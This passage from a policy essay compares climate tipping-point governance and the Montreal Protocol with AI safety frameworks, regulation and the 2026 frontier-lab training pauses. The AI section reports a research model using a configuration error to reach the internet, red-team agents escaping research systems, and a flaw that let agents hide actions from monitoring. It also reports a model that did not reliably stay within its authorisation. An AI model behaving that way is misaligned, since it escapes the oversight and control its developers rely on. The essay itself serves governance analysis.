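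Nobody can measure *T* for an ice sheet whose threshold is uncertain by more than a degree, so the formula can't yield a reliable number. But it shows that urgency depends on how slowly economies change as well as on how near the threshold is. Lenton's side of the argument has since grown into a large research programme. The first Global Tipping Points report (2023) had more than 200 contributing authors and includes a section on governing tipping points.

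Kopp and colleagues accept that many of these changes are dangerous and worth studying, but object to grouping them under one label. Reviews of tipping points often put ice sheets, whose loss is irreversible but slow, alongside Arctic summer ice, which researchers no longer generally expect to tip. The word "point" also suggests a precise level that scientists could find if they knew more. But in at least some climate models, the same emissions may or may not shut down the Atlantic circulation, depending on chance, so no single temperature separates safety from collapse in such a system.

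Researchers adopted the term "tipping point" partly to make people feel the urgency of cutting emissions. Kopp and colleagues doubt that it has this effect, because people act on threats that seem certain and close, and governments change policy after visible disasters such as floods. A collapsing ocean current, by contrast, would be hard to recognise while it was happening.

The evidence on how talk of tipping points affects people is thin. A British survey found that people knew less about tipping points than about climate change in general, and had more doubt that society could respond to them. In an experiment, some people received information about gradual change, some about tipping points, and some received none. The first two groups did not differ measurably in how controllable they thought climate change was. That result doesn't support either the hope that talk of tipping points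 motivates people or the fear that it paralyses them. The cooperation experiments slightly favour mentioning thresholds, because people contributed more when there was a threshold, even an uncertain one, than when there was none.

Kopp and colleagues argue that the idea of a tipping point is useful in governance only if someone can specify an action they would take if they knew one was about to be crossed, and would not take otherwise. Coastal planners already prepare for a rapid loss of ice without needing a special policy for tipping points. For most other tipping points, Kopp and colleagues can find only two responses, which are cutting emissions faster, as everyone should anyway, and attempting emergency measures such as reflecting sunlight.

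Overshoot weakens this argument. Once governments plan to exceed 1.5 °C and return, it matters which parts of the climate can survive 70 years above it. Governments would need to know this to choose how fast to come back down and whether a lower peak is worth more than an earlier return. But the label "tipping point" doesn't specify a part's response time or its reversibility. Governments would need these stated separately for each part, which is close to what Kopp and colleagues recommend.

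David Armstrong McKay, who led the 2022 review of thresholds, defends the term "tipping point" in *'Metaphors can grow legs'* (McKenzie, 2025). He thinks it conveys that some changes become locked in for generations, which "gradual damage" does not. He concedes that people often take thresholds to be more definite than they are, and that this encourages both emergency interventions and fatalism.

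### Delay before the number and fatalism after it

The same worry applies more strongly to the temperature limit because it is a single, widely known number. Before the world reaches 1.5 °C, the limit can look like permission to warm that far, and a carbon budget of 130 billion tonnes can look like an allowance. Plans to remove carbon dioxide later can make it seem safe to emit more, although nobody has shown that removal will work at the scale required. Emissions continued for many other reasons, so it is hard to say how much delay the limit caused.

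Kopp and colleagues cite a study in which negotiators at the 2017 climate talks commonly confused the temperature targets with tipping points. People who make this mistake might support risky measures to keep warming at 1.49 °C, or give up at 1.51 °C. They might also stop trusting scientists if warming passed 1.5 °C with no visible catastrophe. In PBS's *Global warming will exceed 1.5 degree limit, UN says*, climate scientist Andrew Weaver says that the limit is not "some magical climate cliff" and that every tenth of a degree avoided means less damage.

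Governments have not given up so far. Even the failed draft in Antalya kept the 1.5 °C goal, and about 80 countries there signed a separate target for electrification. The more likely risk is that governments keep the goal but it stops constraining them. If the world can exceed the limit for seventy years with no consequence for anyone and still count it as the goal, it puts little pressure on next year's budget. According to JIRCAS's summary, UNEP argues that overshoot is a reason for greater urgency and does not justify delay. The next round of national plans will show whether governments treat it that way.

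### The ozone treaty

Governments dealt very differently with the thinning of the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the family of chemicals that includes Freon, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. In 1985 countries signed a convention that acknowledged the danger but required almost nothing. That same year British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica had been thinning drastically every spring, which no model had predicted.

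The Montreal Protocol followed in 1987, before researchers had firmly established that CFCs caused the ozone hole. It required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, which would not have been enough to save the ozone layer. Most importantly, it lets the parties tighten the cuts for chemicals already on the list, based on reports that panels of scientists and engineers write at least every four years. If the parties cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds vote that includes most developing and most developed countries binds all of them without a new treaty. By 1992 rich countries had agreed to end production of CFCs by 1996, except for a few essential uses.

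Other provisions encouraged countries to join the Montreal Protocol. Members could not trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members. Developing countries had ten more years to comply, and from 1990 a fund paid their extra costs. Every country in the UN eventually joined, and the parties have phased out nearly 99% of the controlled chemicals.

Scientists used monitoring to check governments' reports as well as the ozone layer. In 2018 they noticed that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling more slowly than it would if nobody were making it. The following year, they used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the excess emissions to eastern China. The authorities there tightened enforcement, and emissions soon fell again.

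| Test | Climate | Ozone |
|---|---|---|
| Was the danger named? | Yes, in 1992, without a level | Yes, in 1985, without a level |
| Is there a limit with a margin? | A limit since 2010, with no margin below the lowest estimated thresholds | No limit on ozone loss, but dates for ending production |
| Are there binding duties? | Countries must submit plans but choose what is in them | Yes, with deadlines, trade restrictions and funding |
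| Is there monitoring? | Good for temperature and emissions, poor for thresholds | Good, and able to catch undeclared production |
| Is there a plan for exceeding the limit? | Scientific pathways that governments have not agreed to carry out | No separate plan, but a rule for tightening the cuts |

Climate negotiators agreed on an outcome and left each country to decide its contribution, whereas ozone negotiators agreed on contributions without fixing an outcome. The ozone negotiators therefore had no single number to argue over or give up on. The ozone treaty could start weak because its rules made it easy to strengthen. The Paris Agreement also relies on countries doing more over time, but each country decides for itself whether to do so, and the annual conference can't overrule by vote those that refuse.

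The Montreal Protocol's design does not fully explain its success. A few dozen companies made CFCs, substitutes were soon available, and the chemicals were a small part of the economy, whereas fossil fuels still supply most of the world's energy. If the parties to a climate treaty voted by two-thirds to end coal, the countries that depend on it would probably leave.

The ozone layer could also recover from a late response. Governments acted only after the hole had formed. Because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, the 2022 scientific assessment projects that ozone over Antarctica will return to its 1980 level only around 2066. The recovery is slow, but it follows the decline in chlorine and shows no sign of hysteresis, so governments could reverse the damage by removing its cause even after crossing the threshold. If negotiators take the same approach to an ice sheet, tightening the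 rules only after damage appears, the ice might keep shrinking even once the cause is gone.

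## Limits and pauses in AI governance

No AI treaty sets amounts and deadlines as the Montreal Protocol did for CFCs. AI companies set most of the limits on AI themselves, though the European Union has binding rules. As in climate governance, a scheme can be tested by whether it identifies the danger, sets a limit with a margin, binds anyone, provides for monitoring, and includes a plan in case the limit fails.

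### Levels, red lines and audits

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and one at the Critical level could create unprecedented ones. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing a High model, and for a Critical model it also needs them during development. The levels apply to biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself.

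When a model reaches a capability level, its developer takes on extra duties but can still go ahead, whereas a true limit would forbid the model. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that its forthcoming model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity. According to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it confirmed the rating on 1 September. Two days later it began releasing Astra to selected customers, with the strongest cyber abilities restricted.

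Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Gradual disempowerment might count as irremediable, but it would probably not count as measurable, because there is no agreed way to measure human control. OpenAI also handles persuasion outside the framework, partly through rules on how people use its products, although persuasion is one way AI could damage people's judgement.

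*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes company commitments like these as often vague and openly preliminary. Karnofsky defends them as first versions that companies can improve with experience, since mature research on the risks could take decades. The Montreal Protocol also started weak, but its parties tightened it together, whereas a company revises its framework alone and can also loosen it.

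In February 2026, Anthropic released the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* (February 2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, which makes a pause least likely when competition is closest.

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but each company writes its own, much as each country writes its own climate plan. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one framework for the law and kept a separate policy "for real".

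In September 2025 more than 200 public figures, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. This nonbinding appeal urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do and that people must never use it for. Its examples included AI controlling nuclear weapons and AI systems copying themselves without permission.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has imposed legal duties on companies that offer general-purpose models, and heavier ones if a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

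On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the accord's four layers of control. Companies monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor makes its own assessment, and an independent board committee oversees everything.

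According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the accord is one page long. Its signatories accept that it may later "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A new federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on 4 October.

| Test | OpenAI's framework | EU duties | White House accord |
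|---|---|---|---|
| Danger named | Yes, for three kinds of capability | Yes, including loss of control | Yes, mainly weapons and hacking |
| Limit with a margin | No, but two levels that require safeguards | No, but a size of training run that brings duties | No |
| Binding duties | Few, since the company sets its own | Yes | No |
| Monitoring | Mostly by the company | Company tests and incident reports | Internal teams and an outside auditor |
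| Plan for exceeding the limit | Hold the model back until safeguards are adequate | Regulators can seek a model's withdrawal | Fix the problem |

### Limits on how much people delegate

These schemes all apply to what a model can do, or to particular incidents and uses. None limits how much of its work a society hands over to AI. Capping AI's abilities would not stop delegation from growing, because people can keep finding new uses for existing models. In Park and colleagues' simulation, people's skills collapsed although the AI never improved.

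Some rules restrict the delegation of individual decisions to AI. European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. The AI Act requires that people be able to oversee and override AI systems in high-risk uses. But an official who approves a thousand AI decisions a day might comply with such rules each time and still lose the skill to judge those decisions.

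The rules on emergency oil stocks are closer to a limit on dependence. Countries in the International Energy Agency must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of their net oil imports, so a country that imports more has to store more. A similar rule for AI could require hospitals, ports and ministries to keep enough trained staff to meet essential demand without it. The requirement would grow as they delegated more work to AI, and regulators could enforce it without knowing where the threshold lies for society as a whole.

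### The pauses of 2026

In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face attack in July and early evidence that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI also stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then resumed individual workloads after checking them. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*.

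Another pause began around 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and running them internally. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that both resumed on 1 October. During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of OpenAI's research systems. They found unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws before resuming.

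Earlier in the year, a review by METR and another outside evaluator, Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

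Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

Anthropic reported on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks in the summer and halted outside cyber evaluations. In November it postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He presents such measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

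Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). It had released two, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier that month, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*.

These episodes are good evidence that AI companies can still stop. In each case, somebody had the authority to halt the work and was willing to accept the consequences. The September pause also resembled the drills that could measure control, because OpenAI's staff had to work for 11 days without the company's most capable models. A record of which tasks slowed down, and by how much, would show how dependent the staff had become on those models.

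But an 11-day pause is too short to show whether people have lost a skill, and OpenAI relied on AI to end it. AI agents found the flaws, and automated systems now watch for suspicious behaviour. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. If people could no longer check that work, the company could still pause, but it would depend on AI to judge when it was safe to resume.

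The pauses also affected how companies build and test AI, and the shelved model had not yet reached the public. No hospital or port had to do without a system it relied on, so the pauses are weak evidence about whether a society could take work back from AI.

Pausing also put companies at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about a quarter of a six-month lead. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Companies have shown that they can pause for days or weeks, but Anthropic's revised policy suggests that it would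 not attempt a long pause without a clear lead.

### Proposals for slowing down together

If every company slowed down at once, none would lose ground to the others. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that countries might agree to limit how fast AI capability grows each year, much as the 1990 Stockholm group proposed a limit on the rate of warming. In 2026 Anthropic raised the idea of a global mechanism to slow or pause development, loosely modeled on missile treaties, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

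The open letter "Pacing the Frontier", published in July 2026, asked for government support for an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a deliberate slowdown, but left open when to use them. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a country, or worldwide, build AI above a specified level of capability. It suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be better than waiting for an international agreement.

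In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for a slowdown because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face but more capable could cause catastrophic damage. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He argues that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. As with the dam, waiting is valuable because people can learn in the meantime.

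Under Dario Amodei's three-step plan, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek coordination with authoritarian states. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the full plan.

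On 30 November Amodei proposed a law with a "speed limit". For 60 to 90 days, no one could use a much more capable new model to develop its successors, except for safety work. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, according to Freedom Bunker.

If each model helps build the next, and building takes *B* days after a wait of *W* days, a new generation arrives every *B* + *W* days. When *B* is 180, a 60-day wait makes the cycle a third longer. If AI cuts *B* to 10, the same wait makes the cycle seven times as long. However fast building becomes, a 60-day wait allows at most six generations a year, while a 14-day wait allows 26. The rule would therefore have the most effect when development was about to accelerate out of control, although it does not limit how much more capable each generation can be. It is also the closest of these proposals to a limit on delegation, because it slows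 the handover of one kind of work, the design of AI.

Amodei would also let regulators block models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. He would leave a government agency to set the thresholds, so his proposal identifies a danger without setting a numerical limit, as the 1992 climate convention did.

OpenAI proposed perplexity as a measure the same day, building on an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Perplexity shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, and better models score lower. Companies would have to test their models on the same text and keep it out of their training data. Like the carbon budget, perplexity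 can be measured, but somebody would still have to set the threshold at which a score becomes dangerous. Under OpenAI's proposal, permission to pass the first threshold would depend on whether developers can monitor the model, because more capable models have become harder to monitor.

OpenAI also wants to limit how far AI exceeds human capabilities, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system (one that shares its makers' intentions) if they could not understand it. The limit could rise as human capabilities grow. By the same reasoning, it should fall if people lose skills by delegating to AI, but perplexity measures only the AI, so it would not show that loss.

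Some critics reject any shared slowdown. According to Alberto's newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump refused one, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Amodei's conditions help explain the Chinese reaction. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he insists a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and that he supports restricting China's access to advanced chips.

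The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam objects that Amodei has no plan for keeping regulators in check, although they could shut AI down. This concern is also serious for anyone who fears gradual disempowerment. Le Pogam also expects large companies to write the rules and shut out newcomers. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, but a newcomer would lose that exemption as it caught up with the leaders.

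Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He cites the danger that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, the technology's benefits, and his belief that companies can build it safely. thezvi finds the plan too weak, asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that included everyone, and doubts that the required tests and audits would have any force. He says evaluators are not getting the full access that companies promised, partly because companies want to protect their intellectual property. A company deciding whether to slow down would have to rely on those evaluators to know whether its rivals had slowed down too.
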